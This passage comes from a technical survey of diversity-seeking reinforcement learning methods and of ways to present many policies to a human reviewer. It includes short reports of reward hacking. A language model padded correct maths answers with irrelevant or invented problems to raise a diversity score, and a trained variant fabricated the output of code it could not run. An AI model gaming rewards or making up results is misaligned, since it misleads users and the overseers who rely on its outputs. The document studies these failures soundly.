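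Zahavy and colleagues also compared ways of combining DOMiNO's repulsion reward with the return. With the right settings, SMERL's rule did about as well as DOMiNO's, but many other settings gave worse sets of policies. SMERL needs a diversity weight in addition to α, and the best weight for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes. This comparison favours an adjustable weight over a fixed one. Zahavy and colleagues don't claim that DOMiNO beats the complete SMERL method, and the comparison doesn't show that it does, because every version used DOMiNO's reward.

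The robustness tests with an altered walker, described in the opening section, included a control set of ten policies that all maximised the task reward. Choosing the best of ten gives any method an advantage over a single policy, and this control separates that advantage from the effect of diversity. Under small changes, DOMiNO only matched an ordinary policy. SMERL also produced useful sets after tuning, but had difficulty matching DOMiNO across all the changes and tasks.

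Zahavy and colleagues also tried replacing the joint positions and velocities with features from inside the agent's network. Diversity, measured with the joint features, averaged 1.21 over 20 repetitions for sets trained on those features and 1.01 for sets trained on the learned features. Learned features may therefore be usable where joint positions aren't available, as with camera images, although this test didn't use images.

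DOMiNO has not been proven to find the most diverse set, because the theory it uses applies to convex minimisation problems and maximising distances is not one. Training also aims for the minimum return but doesn't guarantee it, and a walker policy in the 2021 experiments fell short.

Still, the constraint fails in a more useful way than the weighted sum on tasks where policies can differ only by performing badly. It tends to return good policies that resemble one another, while a weighted sum may alternate between performance and diversity and achieve neither. Redundant options are easier for a person to deal with than incompetent ones. However, the minimum applies only to the proxy return, and which policies it excludes when the proxy is wrong is a separate problem.

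Research on such sets since DOMiNO includes DUPLEX ("diverse universal features for policy exploration"), which Borja León, Francesco Riccio and colleagues published in 2024.

### Withholding reward for known strategies

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, put the constraint on diversity instead of return:

maximise v(π), subject to D(π, πⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier policy πⱼ

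One way to measure how much a new policy differs from an earlier policy πⱼ is by how unlikely the new policy's actions would be under πⱼ. For one trajectory, the score is the sum of −log πⱼ(a | s) over all steps. An action with probability 0.9 under πⱼ adds about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Suppose C is the earlier policy and the robot takes one action per second. C gives a probability of 0.9 to each of its usual actions and 0.01 to swerving, pausing or turning right. In the right-hand corridor, which C has never visited, it gives 0.25 to each action.

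| Trip | Actions | Score against C | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's usual trip | 10 | 1.1 | 100 |
| C's trip with one pause | 11 | 5.7 | 99 |
| A, with two swerving actions | 12 | 10.3 | 98 |
| B, on the right | 13 | 21.2 | 97 |

The method, called RSPO, gives the task reward only for trips that score at least δ against every earlier policy. With δ = 15, only B qualifies. With δ = 10, A also qualifies and is chosen for its higher return. With δ = 5, the chosen policy makes the robot pause for a second and then drive through the vase as before.

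A new policy starts out acting at random, and early in training the filter may reject most of its trips. RSPO still learns from the rejected trips. It replaces their task reward with a reward of −log πⱼ(a | s) at each step, which encourages actions that the earlier policy would not take. This switch of rewards gives the method its name.

Zhou and colleagues recognise that the second reward can lead to changes in action that nobody would notice, like the pause, so they add a bonus based on the task reward. After training each policy, they train a network to predict that policy's rewards. Later policies earn the bonus when this network predicts their rewards badly, which steers them towards new sources of reward. This helps in games with several ways to score, but not with the vase, because driving through it earns the same −1 per second as driving past it.

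*Diversity for Contingency* (2023) objects that such constraints keep an agent from using actions that earlier policies were likely to take. This matters when different solutions share some steps, as two delivery routes may when both begin with the same long hallway. RSPO adds up how unlikely the actions are over the whole trip, so a shared hallway doesn't rule out a new route, but the rest of the trip must contain enough unlikely actions to reach δ.

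Six rounds of RSPO produced six visibly different winning strategies on a difficult battle map in the strategy game StarCraft II. Zhou and colleagues also report that RSPO was the first method to learn the best strategy in a set of stag-hunt games without built-in knowledge of them. In a stag hunt, players gain most by cooperating but lose out if their partner doesn't.

These games are also a reason not to require a minimum return. When several agents interact, different stable combinations of strategies can have very different payoffs, and a threshold such as α = 0.9 would exclude those with lower payoffs. Omitting the minimum is sensible for someone who wants to analyse a game. Someone choosing a policy to use would need to check the returns separately, because RSPO looks for policies that small changes can't improve, and such a policy may still be far from the best. RSPO may also return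 a policy that small changes could improve, since a policy may stop exactly at the limit δ, where the constraint prevents those changes. A method for finding strategies in a hockey game, discussed with the evidence from people and testers, likewise withholds reward for known strategies.

### One at a time or all together

Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient, RSPO and the 2021 method train policies one after another, while DOMiNO trains them together. Sequential training lets the designer stop whenever the set is large enough, but the policies can't be trained in parallel because each depends on the finished earlier ones. Joint training can use parallel computation and, as in DOMiNO, a shared network, but the designer has to fix the number of policies in advance.

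The total training needed depends on how hard the rarer strategies are to find. Zhou and colleagues argue that when some strategies are much easier to learn than others, a jointly trained population often ends up with identical-looking policies. The population may then need to be very large before any member finds a rare strategy. A sequential method uses each new round to look for a strategy the earlier rounds missed. In Masood and Doshi-Velez's simulations, each round took only 200,000 steps, and a complete set took less than the million steps given to each of the other diversity methods.

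When policies are found one at a time, the earlier ones also limit how different the later ones can be. Suppose a robot can cross a hall anywhere between the left wall, at 0, and the right wall, at 1, and the middle is slightly faster. The first policy crosses at 0.5, so the second can be at most 0.5 away. Two policies trained together could cross at 0 and 1, twice as far apart. DOMiNO would not find that pair, because its first policy is still trained only on the task reward.

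On the other hand, sequential training gives each new policy a fixed set of earlier policies to differ from. In joint training, the diversity reward changes whenever another policy changes, so behavior that was new earlier in training may no longer be. But if the first policy in the 2021 method learns badly, the estimate of v* stays too low, and so does the minimum return for every later policy, whereas DOMiNO keeps updating its estimate.

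### Repulsive Population Policy Optimization

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to a weighted sum but train the whole set together. Their method, RePPO, comes from quality-diversity research and needs behaviour descriptors, but it has no archive. It starts from an objective for a set of N policies:

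S = Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ √(fᵢ fⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

Here fᵢ is the return of policy i, which must be positive, bᵢ is its list of descriptors, and ℓ now sets how far the repulsion reaches. If two policies each return 100 and have the same descriptors, the score is 200 − 100 = 100, the same as for one policy alone. If their descriptors are ℓ apart, the score is 163, and it approaches 200 as the distance grows. The penalty increases with the policies' returns, so two poor policies with the same behaviour incur only a small one.

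If the descriptors are sums or averages of something measured at each step, such as foot contact, each policy can follow the gradient of S by maximising an ordinary reward:

W × r_task + p · m(s, a)

Here m(s, a) contains the measurements for that step. The weights p point away from nearby policies, especially those with high returns, and the algorithm recalculates p as the population changes.

Using the exact formula for W harmed training. When several good policies behave alike, as they often do early in training, W can become negative. The algorithm then rewards a policy for lowering its return, since a worse policy would overlap less. In a test on the simulated humanoid, training collapsed in all three repetitions, and the best policy averaged 282 points instead of 8,336. Hedayatian and colleagues therefore fix W at 1 and limit the size of p. The final method no longer solves the original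 objective exactly, but it always rewards each policy for improving at the task.

They trained 32 policies for each of four simulated robots, using foot contact as the descriptors. The main comparison excluded policies whose return was below 10% of the best found by any method, or below 25% for the ant. The table shows the remaining policies' mean return and their Vendi score, the effective number of distinct behaviours. DCRL-ME is the descriptor-conditioned method that generates candidates for chosen cells.

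| Robot and measure | Independent PPO | DCRL-ME | PPGA | RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, mean return | 3,683 | 1,174 | 752 | 3,011 |
| Ant, Vendi score | 1.10 | 2.69 | 1.16 | 1.82 |
| HalfCheetah, mean return | 9,125 | 4,471 | 2,659 | 4,419 |
| HalfCheetah, Vendi score | 1.04 | 5.55 | 3.17 | 6.02 |
| Humanoid, mean return | 6,744 | 4,263 | 6,298 | 6,130 |
| Humanoid, Vendi score | 1.28 | 3.27 | 2.99 | 6.38 |
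| Walker2D, mean return | 6,191 | 3,214 | 2,608 | 4,035 |
| Walker2D, Vendi score | 1.15 | 5.21 | 4.26 | 4.59 |

Running PPO 32 times independently produced strong policies that nearly all behaved alike. RePPO had the highest product of mean return and Vendi score on every robot, and its best policy usually came close to the best from independent PPO. The humanoid result is the most convincing, because RePPO produced about five times the effective number of behaviours while its mean return was 9% lower.

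On HalfCheetah, RePPO's mean return was less than half that of independent PPO. RePPO still scores higher on the product because its Vendi score is almost six times as high. This may be a poor trade-off for someone who wants near-optimal options. Its mean return is only about 43% of the best return, so most of the policies must fall below α = 0.9. Unlike DOMiNO, RePPO doesn't require a minimum return, and a 10% filter applied afterwards is far more lenient than DOMiNO's usual threshold.

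The filter also affects the comparison. Without it, the archives from DCRL-ME and PPGA were much more diverse on the ant than RePPO's set. Hedayatian and colleagues found many ants in these archives standing almost still with different legs off the ground, so they raised the threshold to 25%. That is a good reason, but they chose the threshold after seeing the results.

In further tests on the humanoid, raising the limit on p from 0.1 to 1 increased the Vendi score from 3.9 to 6.3 with almost no change in mean return. Raising it to 8 added little diversity and reduced the mean return by about a quarter. Adding policies also increased diversity, but with diminishing gains. With the same total amount of training, 8 policies had a Vendi score of 3.8, 32 had 6.3 and 64 had 7.0.

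### Video games and language models

Hedayatian and colleagues next trained sets of eight policies to play four Atari games from screen images. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the policies trained with independent PPO always patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO's policies spread over different depths, and in four of five repetitions the best one stayed just below the surface. RePPO's best score averaged 3,382, against 1,907 for independent PPO, so searching for variety also led to a better solution in this game. In the other three games, the best scores were close.

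Hedayatian and colleagues write that RePPO produced more diverse policies than both rival methods in the Atari tests. By their own figures, however, the archive-based method RefQD had a higher Vendi score than RePPO in Ms. Pac-Man (3.65 against 3.38), though its policies played much worse, with a mean score of 474 against 2,088.

In the last test, Hedayatian and colleagues used RePPO to train five variants of each of two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, to solve mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The descriptors measured how much of a solution was code, how much was mathematical notation, how much used lists or headings, and how often the model checked its own work. Incorrect answers counted as neutral on every descriptor, so a variant couldn't become distinctive by writing wrong answers in an unusual style.

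| Model and method | Accuracy per attempt | Vendi score | Variant identified from its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, independent PPO | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, independent PPO | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

The last column gives how often a simple classifier correctly guessed which of the five variants had written a solution, where chance is 20%. RePPO made the variants much easier to tell apart but lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. Prompting the untrained models for different styles changed the style less and reduced accuracy more.

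But the variants differed mostly in presentation. On a problem about seating six girls and two boys, all five Qwen3 variants used the same argument, whether they wrote it as prose, a numbered list or a solution with Python code at the end. A student who didn't understand that argument would gain little from seeing it five times. With 40 attempts per problem, the RePPO set solved almost exactly as many problems as the independently trained set.

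One Qwen3 variant included Python code in 92% of its solutions. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, which matched the real result only about half the time. Some of Granite's solutions repeated the same check several times. Both behaviors raised the descriptor scores, which counted code and checks without testing whether they were useful.

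## What a diversity measure assumes, and how measures can be learned

RePPO's five Qwen3 variants scored higher on diversity than independently trained ones, although all five solved the seating problem with the same argument. A diversity score is useful to a person choosing among policies only if four assumptions hold, and each can fail. The features must include what the person cares about, and the distance between two policies must match how different they look. An average must describe a policy fairly even if the policy behaves in several ways, and differences that appear in training must persist elsewhere.

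### How an archive loses acceptable policies

Suppose a MAP-Elites archive has one cell for the left route and one for the right. As shown earlier, the left cell keeps C instead of A, whichever the search finds first. The owner would have approved of A, but the algorithm discards it before anyone sees it.

Policy B is kept only because no policy can get a higher return by breaking something on the right-hand route. If there were a second vase on that route, and driving through it saved two seconds, a policy that did so would take 11 seconds and have a return of 99, so it would replace B.

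| Building | Left cell | Right cell | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vase | C (100) | B (97) | 100% | 197 |
| A vase on each route | C (100) | Through the second vase (99) | 100% | 199 |

The second archive has full coverage and a higher QD-score, but contains no acceptable policy. A longer search would only make the algorithm more likely to find the shortcuts. In general, an acceptable policy loses its cell if the search finds an unacceptable policy in that cell with a higher return.

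Smaller cells can preserve A by accident. If the descriptor is delivery time in whole seconds, A falls in the 12-second cell and C in the 10-second cell, so the archive keeps both, even though no descriptor records the vase. But a robot that drives through the vase and then waits two seconds also takes 12 seconds and has a return of 98, the same as A, so the archive keeps whichever of the two it receives first.

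Keeping the two best policies in each cell doesn't solve the problem either, because a copy of C that pauses for one second has a return of 99 and takes the second slot ahead of A. Methods without cells, such as DOMiNO, have the same problem. If their features don't include the vase, the distance between A and C is zero, so nothing pushes a policy from one towards the other.

### Features that help the search and features that matter to people

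Justin Pugh and colleagues studied how the choice of descriptor affects the search itself. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015) introduced a benchmark for comparing quality-diversity algorithms and found that their performance depends on how closely the descriptor is aligned with the measure of quality. This is because the descriptor both produces variety and helps the search get past deceptive rewards, as *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* explains.

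In a maze, for example, a robot's final position shows how far it got, so an archive sorted by final position keeps stepping stones towards the goal, even if they lie in a direction that the reward discourages. An archive sorted by the robot's final heading may not keep them. Combining several descriptors in one run can partly overcome this problem.

"Aligned" here means aligned with the reward, not necessarily with what people care about. A descriptor that records whether the vase is broken would separate A from C, but it would do little to help the robot find fast routes. A designer who picks descriptors for their benchmark scores may therefore leave out the one the owner needs. The hockey study discussed later gives a real example, in which the measure did not record goals scored without a shot.

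### Distances that do not match what people see

Fu and colleagues use a small grid to show that comparing policies by their actions can be misleading. People would say that two policies that move along the diagonal are more like each other than like one that moves along the edge, but measures based on actions can fail to reflect this.

For example, three robots cross a grid from the bottom-left corner to a point four squares right and four squares up. The first alternates between moving right and up, starting with right. The second also alternates but starts with up. The third moves right four times, then up four times.

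| Pair of paths | Moves that differ, out of 8 | Average distance apart, in squares |
|---|---|---|
| First and second staircase | 8 | 1.0 |
| First staircase and edge | 4 | 1.5 |

The two staircases look almost the same but differ in every move. The path along the edge looks quite different but shares half its moves with the first staircase. Comparing positions instead of moves makes the first staircase closer to the second than to the edge path, as a person would expect.

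Fu and colleagues found the same problem in a football game. An idle player has no effect on the team's strategy, but giving that player different actions under different policies raises an action-based diversity score. An algorithm that maximises such a score can return policies that look alike. Fu and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between states. This corrects the order in the grid example, but it would separate A from C only slightly, because their paths are only half a metre apart.

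A diversity score can also mislead because of how it combines distances. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a language model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers. A model trained on quality alone named Tokyo 97 times. When they added a reward for the average distance between answers, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 answers. A reward based on the determinant of the similarity table produced 11 different cities, although Budapest made up 45 of the answers. The average-distance reward had the weakness shown in the four-point example, which is that two tight clusters score well.

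Chen and colleagues also compared a language model's judgments of diversity with people's. For 18 prompts, the model and human raters each scored how strongly they considered one system's answers more diverse than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both averaged about 0.67 in favour of the same system. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation between the scores they list is only about 0.4. The model therefore agreed with people on the overall comparison but only weakly on individual prompts.

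A program can also detect differences that people don't notice. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained simulated robots by showing people two short clips and asking which was better. The program chose the pairs of clips on which its several reward predictors disagreed most, since answers about those pairs should be the most informative. But these pairs often looked identical to people, for instance because the robot's joints were in only slightly different positions.

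Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting people skip a question and by including more randomly chosen pairs, but people still gave some answers that contradicted the true reward. They were judging which clip was better, but anyone judging similarity would face the same difficulty with clips that look the same.

### Policies with several modes

Expected features and many behaviour descriptors are averages, and quite different policies can have the same average. Suppose one robot always crosses a hall in the middle, at position 0.5. Another tosses a coin and crosses along either the left wall, at 0, or the right wall, at 1. Both average 0.5, so they would fall in the same cell of an archive, although the second robot never goes near the middle.

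Richer features can separate the two robots. A designer could record how close the robot is to each of the points 0, 0.5 and 1, using a Gaussian kernel of width 0.25. The averages are about (0.14, 1, 0.14) for the first robot and (0.50, 0.14, 0.50) for the second.

Even a good measure needs enough runs to estimate the averages. If a policy breaks the vase in one delivery out of ten, there is a 35% chance that ten recorded deliveries include no broken vase. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis acknowledge that their measure, which averages over visited states and actions, may need many runs in highly random environments. A person who watches a single clip has even less information, because the clip can show only one mode of a policy that has several, such as the two-mode policy in the hockey study.

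### Differences that depend on the training environment

A descriptor records what a policy did in the environment where the designer ran it. Policy A might avoid the vase because its camera detects it or, if the vase stood in the same place throughout training, because it learned to swerve by half a metre at that point in the corridor. If a cleaner moves the vase half a metre to the side, the second version of A drives into it, while C passes safely. The archive entry "vase intact" was true of both versions in training, so the owner can't use it to tell which one they have.

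Researchers often test diverse collections under changed conditions, but they usually measure return. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, for example, changed the friction and the robot's mass in a two-legged walking task. They plotted the return of the best policy in each collection against the size of the change, and used the area under the curve to measure robustness. The collection from their method, AutoQD, had an area of 1,430 for friction and 296 for mass, compared with 1,309 and 272 for the best of the five alternatives. They also counted how many policies kept at least 70% or 90% of the best original return.

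These results don't show whether two policies that walked differently on the original ground still walked differently on the new one. To find out, a designer would have to rerun the policies under the new conditions and recompute the descriptors.

### Raising the diversity score with irrelevant text

An algorithm that maximises a diversity reward may increase it in ways nobody wanted. Chen and colleagues observed this when they trained a language model on grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote several responses to each problem. Each response received a reward if its final answer was correct, and the group received a diversity reward based on the determinant of the matrix of similarities between whole responses.

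The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. In one case it worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then began a new multiple-choice question about sums of powers of five. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the extra text could not lower it. But the extra text made the responses less similar, which raised the diversity score.

Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the original problem, so that unrelated text would earn less. The model then added text that was only superficially related. For example, after correctly calculating the length of a man's lunches and breaks, it invented and solved a problem about how long he walked his dog. Replacing the check on the final answer with a reward model, a network that scores the whole response, stopped the behaviour. They list the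 need for a reward model as a limitation, since many reasoning tasks use only a check on the answer.

The delivery robot could similarly raise its diversity score without making its deliveries more varied. If the time penalty ends when the parcel arrives but the program keeps recording the robot's position, the robot can drive in a distinctive loop after each delivery.

Rewarding diversity can also reduce quality without any such trick. In a separate test on following instructions, Chen and colleagues weakened a term that limits the diversity reward. The share of unique four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

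### Descriptors learned by compression

One response to these problems is to learn the descriptors instead of having the designer choose them. AURORA, which Antoine Cully introduced in 2019 and later developed with Luca Grillotti, does this with an autoencoder. The program collects data from the policies in its archive and trains the autoencoder to compress the data into a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them. Those numbers serve as the descriptor. As the search finds new behaviour, the program can retrain the autoencoder and sort the archive again.

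In the version that Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested, the autoencoder compresses the last state of an episode. A second version, LSTM-AURORA, uses a network with a memory to compress the whole trajectory.

Compression keeps whatever varies most in the data, so whether it keeps information about the vase depends on what else varies. Suppose the data contain only the last state of each episode, and that state records whether the vase is broken. All deliveries end at the same door, so the vase may be the main difference between episodes, and the autoencoder would probably keep it. When the data cover whole trips, the route accounts for far more of the variance. For example, if half the policies drive ten metres to the right of the others, and half break the vase, the variance is 25 for the sideways position in metres and 0.25 for a feature that is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. A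 method that keeps only the direction of greatest variance would ignore the vase.

AutoQD starts from occupancy measures instead. It summarises them with the averages of random cosine waves described earlier. There are too many of these averages to use directly as descriptors, because the archive would need too many cells. AutoQD therefore looks for the few directions in which the policies in the archive vary most, giving more weight to policies with higher returns. It rescales these directions so that most policies fall between −1 and 1, and continues the search with them as the new descriptors. It repeats this process at intervals.

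Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with five other methods on six simulated robots, with three repetitions. To score the collections, they sorted the policies by hand-designed descriptors such as foot contact. AutoQD had the highest QD-score on every robot. On the four-legged ant it scored 3.6 million, against 1.8 million for an algorithm that searched with the hand-designed descriptors. Both algorithms used the same optimiser, so learned descriptors can sometimes guide a search better than those an expert would pick.

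Results on the Vendi score were less uniform. AutoQD scored highest on four robots. On the half-cheetah, it found many distinct policies that slid forward slowly with subtle joint movements and earned little reward. AURORA did better there on both variety and the combination of variety and return. On one of the two-legged walkers, AutoQD concentrated on the foot joints and missed gaits in which the robot fully lifts its legs, and the hand-designed descriptors did better. The Vendi scores may favour AutoQD, because Hedayatian and Nikolaidis computed them from the same type of averages that AutoQD uses, although with a separate and larger set of waves.

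An occupancy measure describes a policy almost completely, but AutoQD loses some of that information when it reduces hundreds of numbers to a few, so two policies with different averages can still land in the same cell. The width of the kernel also matters, as it did for the swerve around the vase, and AutoQD keeps it fixed. Like AURORA, AutoQD can find differences that no designer thought of, but it does not identify which of them a person would consider important.

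### Quality Diversity through Human Feedback

A person can supply that information without writing down any features. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn a measure from judgments of similarity. In their method, QDHF, a person sees three solutions and judges whether the second or the third is more like the first.

For the delivery robot, the question might be whether policy B or policy C is more like policy A. An owner who cares about the vase would pick B, because A and B both leave it intact. Someone thinking about routes would pick C. The program would learn a different measure from each person's answer, even though the policies are the same.

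QDHF converts each solution x into a list of features and multiplies the list by a table of weights to get a short descriptor z, usually of two numbers. If the person judges x₁ to be more like x₂ than x₃, the loss is

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between descriptors and m is a margin that the designer chooses. Suppose m = 0.5, the distance from z₁ to z₂ is 0.4 and the distance from z₁ to z₃ is 0.7. The order is already right, but the gap is only 0.3, so the loss is 0.2. Training changes the weights until the gap reaches 0.5, and the loss is then zero.

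Judgments about the random policies at the start of a search may not apply to the better policies found later. QDHF therefore collects its judgments in four equal batches, one at the start and the others when 10%, 25% and 50% of the search is complete. Each time, it draws examples from the current archive, updates the weights and sorts the archive again.

Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on a robot arm with ten joints, a maze and a text-to-image model. For the arm and the maze, a program judged similarity instead of a person. It answered 1,000 questions about the arm and 200 about the maze by comparing the true positions of the arm's tip or the robot in the maze. The table gives QD-scores, which Ding and colleagues computed by sorting the solutions according to those true positions.

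| Task and solutions counted | Best version of AURORA | QDHF, all judgments at the start | QDHF | Search using true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, all found during the search | 53.0 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Arm, final archive | 18.3 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Maze, all found during the search | 40.0 | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Maze, final archive | 22.9 | 23.7 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that QDHF closely matches a search that uses the true positions. This is right for the solutions found at any point in the search, but a person would normally choose from the final archive. In the maze, QDHF reached 51% of the cells during the search but kept policies for only 27%. The learned measure probably put policies with different destinations into the same archive cell, so the archive discarded all but one of them. Policy A disappears in the same way when the route is the only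 descriptor.

Wrong answers increase the loss. When Ding and colleagues reversed 20% of the judgments about the arm, the score fell from 72.5 to 62.6 for all solutions and from 56.4 to 35.4 for the final archive.

In the image experiment, DreamSim, a model already trained on human judgments of 20,000 sets of three images, answered 10,000 questions in place of people. People took part only in the evaluation, which collected 50 ratings for each of 100 simple prompts. They preferred QDHF's images in 58% of the ratings and the ordinary image generator's in 32%, and were undecided in the rest. They considered QDHF's images more diverse in 67% of the ratings.

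For a prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people considered QDHF's images more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set. For one cityscape prompt, QDHF's images showed little visible variety, probably because DreamSim measured differences between cityscapes poorly.

### Diversity from Human Feedback

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, DivHF, at the same time in *Diversity from Human Feedback*. The evaluator also sees three solutions, but picks the two that are most alike and the two that are most different, so each answer ranks all three pairs by similarity.

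DivHF uses a network with a memory to read a whole trajectory and produce a descriptor. Let s₁₂ be the similarity between the descriptors of the pair that the person calls most alike, and s₁₃ that of the pair that the person calls most different. DivHF computes the probability that the person would give this answer as

P = exp(λ s₁₂) / (exp(λ s₁₂) + exp(λ s₁₃))

and minimises −log P. The constant λ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, P is 0.65 for λ = 1 and 0.95 for λ = 5. QDHF's loss stops at zero once the gap is wide enough, whereas this loss always gains a little from a wider gap.

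Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on a half-cheetah, a walker, an ant and a humanoid. A program, rather than people, gave all 25,000 answers. It compared the share of time that each foot touched the ground and always gave the correct answer.

The first three numeric columns show how often each method put all three pairs in the right order, which would happen one time in six by chance. The last column compares the QD-score of an archive built with DivHF's descriptor to that of an archive built with the true descriptor.

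| Robot | Autoencoder | QDHF's loss | DivHF | DivHF's QD-score, as a share of the true descriptor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 17.1% | 35.6% | 56.3% | 33% |
| Walker | 24.6% | 55.8% | 65.5% | 50% |
| Ant | 36.5% | 61.2% | 71.9% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25.1% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 48% |

Answers about similarity clearly help, since the autoencoder, which receives none, is barely better than chance on the half-cheetah. But even with 25,000 perfect answers, DivHF's archives had at most half the score of the true descriptor's. Better accuracy didn't always produce a better archive either. On the half-cheetah, a simpler version of DivHF ordered only 34.7% of the examples correctly, but its QD-score was 60% higher than the full version's.

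Wang and colleagues acknowledge the number of questions as a limitation. Each question requires watching three clips, and at ten seconds per question, one person would need about 69 hours to answer 25,000. Hejna and Sadigh considered it reasonable to ask for about a hundred answers. Real people would also make mistakes and disagree with one another, and Wang and colleagues leave differences between people to future work.

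### Using preferences to guide skill discovery

People can also guide skill discovery by saying which behaviour they prefer. *Skill Preferences* (Xiaofei Wang, Kimin Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses human feedback both to extract a robot's skills and to carry them out.

Preferences give different information from similarity judgments. If people consistently prefer A to C, a program can learn to favour careful trips, even though the recorded reward favours C. This could counteract QDOS's bias against careful trips. But preferences push the skills towards what the labellers already like and don't ensure that the skills differ from one another. A method that has to offer several options therefore still needs a diversity measure.

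### Can people label a difference they have not thought of?

In the simulated tests of QDHF and DivHF, the programs that replaced people used formulas for position or foot contact, so the researchers had already defined the relevant difference. These tests show how well the methods recover a known measure, but not whether a person's answers would reveal a new one.

People can react to a difference they hadn't named beforehand, as the physicists did with the tokamak controller, which gives some reason for optimism. An owner who had never thought about vases might likewise notice the broken one in a clip and say that A is more like B than C.

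This works only if the question shows the difference. Suppose 2% of the policies spare the vase and the rest break it. Only about 6% of randomly chosen groups of three would include both outcomes. With 200 questions, the number used in QDHF's maze test, that would be about 12 questions. Some differences also don't show in a clip. For example, a video of the delivery robot would not show how much strain a turn puts on its motors.

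The person also has to give the difference enough weight. If she notices the vase but thinks the question is about routes, she'll say that A is more like C. The program then learns to place A and C closer together, so one is more likely to displace the other.

The data also have to record the difference. In the maze, QDHF's features were the robot's positions over time. If the delivery robot's features were also only positions, the program could learn that half a metre near the vase matters, but the features would not show whether the vase broke, and more answers could not add that information.

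Drawing questions from the archive creates another problem. If the first learned measure puts A and C in the same cell, C displaces A, and later questions can't include A. The owner then can't point out the difference that would have kept A in the archive. Storing some discarded policies and including them in later questions would let her do so.

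## Reducing a large collection to a few policies a person can compare

Suppose an archive contains 1,000 policies and a reviewer has time to study five. Watching two minutes of each policy would take over 33 hours, so a program has to choose which five to show. It can start by removing policies below a minimum return, such as α = 0.95. If hundreds remain, it needs a rule for picking a few to represent the rest.

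### Choosing representatives

Clustering groups similar policies so that a person can be shown one from each group. A common version, k-medoids, picks the k policies that minimise the total distance from each policy to its nearest pick. Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, report that in their earlier work an archive's many cells held relatively few classes of design, so one prototype per class gave a usable overview.

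Farthest-point selection starts with one policy, such as the one with the highest return. It then repeatedly adds the policy that is furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.

For example, suppose eight near-optimal policies cross a lobby at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 14 metres from the left wall, and a person will be shown only two. Clustering separates the first three from the other five and selects the policies at 2 and 9 metres. Farthest-point selection starts with the fastest policy, which crosses at 2 metres, and adds the one at 14 metres. Suppose also that a vase stands in the path of just one of the eight.

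| Position of the vase | Clustering (shows 2 and 9) | Farthest-point selection (shows 2 and 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 metres | Leaves out the policy that breaks it | Shows it |
| 9 metres | Shows it | Leaves it out |
| 3 metres | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

Clustering tends to leave out isolated policies because one distant policy adds little to the total distance, especially in a large collection. Farthest-point selection finds isolated policies but can miss a policy surrounded by many others. With the vase at 3 metres, both rules use the policy at 2 metres to represent the one that breaks the vase. A reviewer who approved the whole group after seeing that representative would also approve the policy that breaks the vase.

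Picking policies at random is also likely to miss rare behaviors. If ten of the 1,000 policies break the vase, a random selection of five has only about a 5% chance of including one of them.

Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, compared six rules for picking four floor plans from a small region of an archive. One rule used k-medoids, and another took the plans nearest the region's four corners, which favours extremes much as farthest-point selection does. They compared each rule with the other five in 12 experiments, giving 60 comparisons per rule. The corner rule's plans were significantly more varied in 58 comparisons but significantly better in none, while those picked by k-medoids were more varied in 13 and better in 31. Plans at the edge of what was feasible tended to score lower, so when choosing policies,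 a rule that favours extremes needs a minimum return even more than clustering does.

### Showing how a policy behaves

The simplest way to present a policy is to show full episodes. These include everything the camera records, but most of a delivery is uneventful driving, and a few episodes can easily miss a rare event.

A program can instead show only selected moments. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir that picks important states and shows each with the states just before and after it. It measures importance as

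importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum are over the possible actions. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also makes the selected moments more varied.

Because the estimates come from the proxy reward, the summary could leave out the moment when C breaks the vase. Beside the vase, the best and worst actions may differ by only a few points, because any mistake delays the delivery by just a few seconds. At the top of a staircase, where a wrong turn would end the delivery, they may differ by 100, so the summary would include the staircase.

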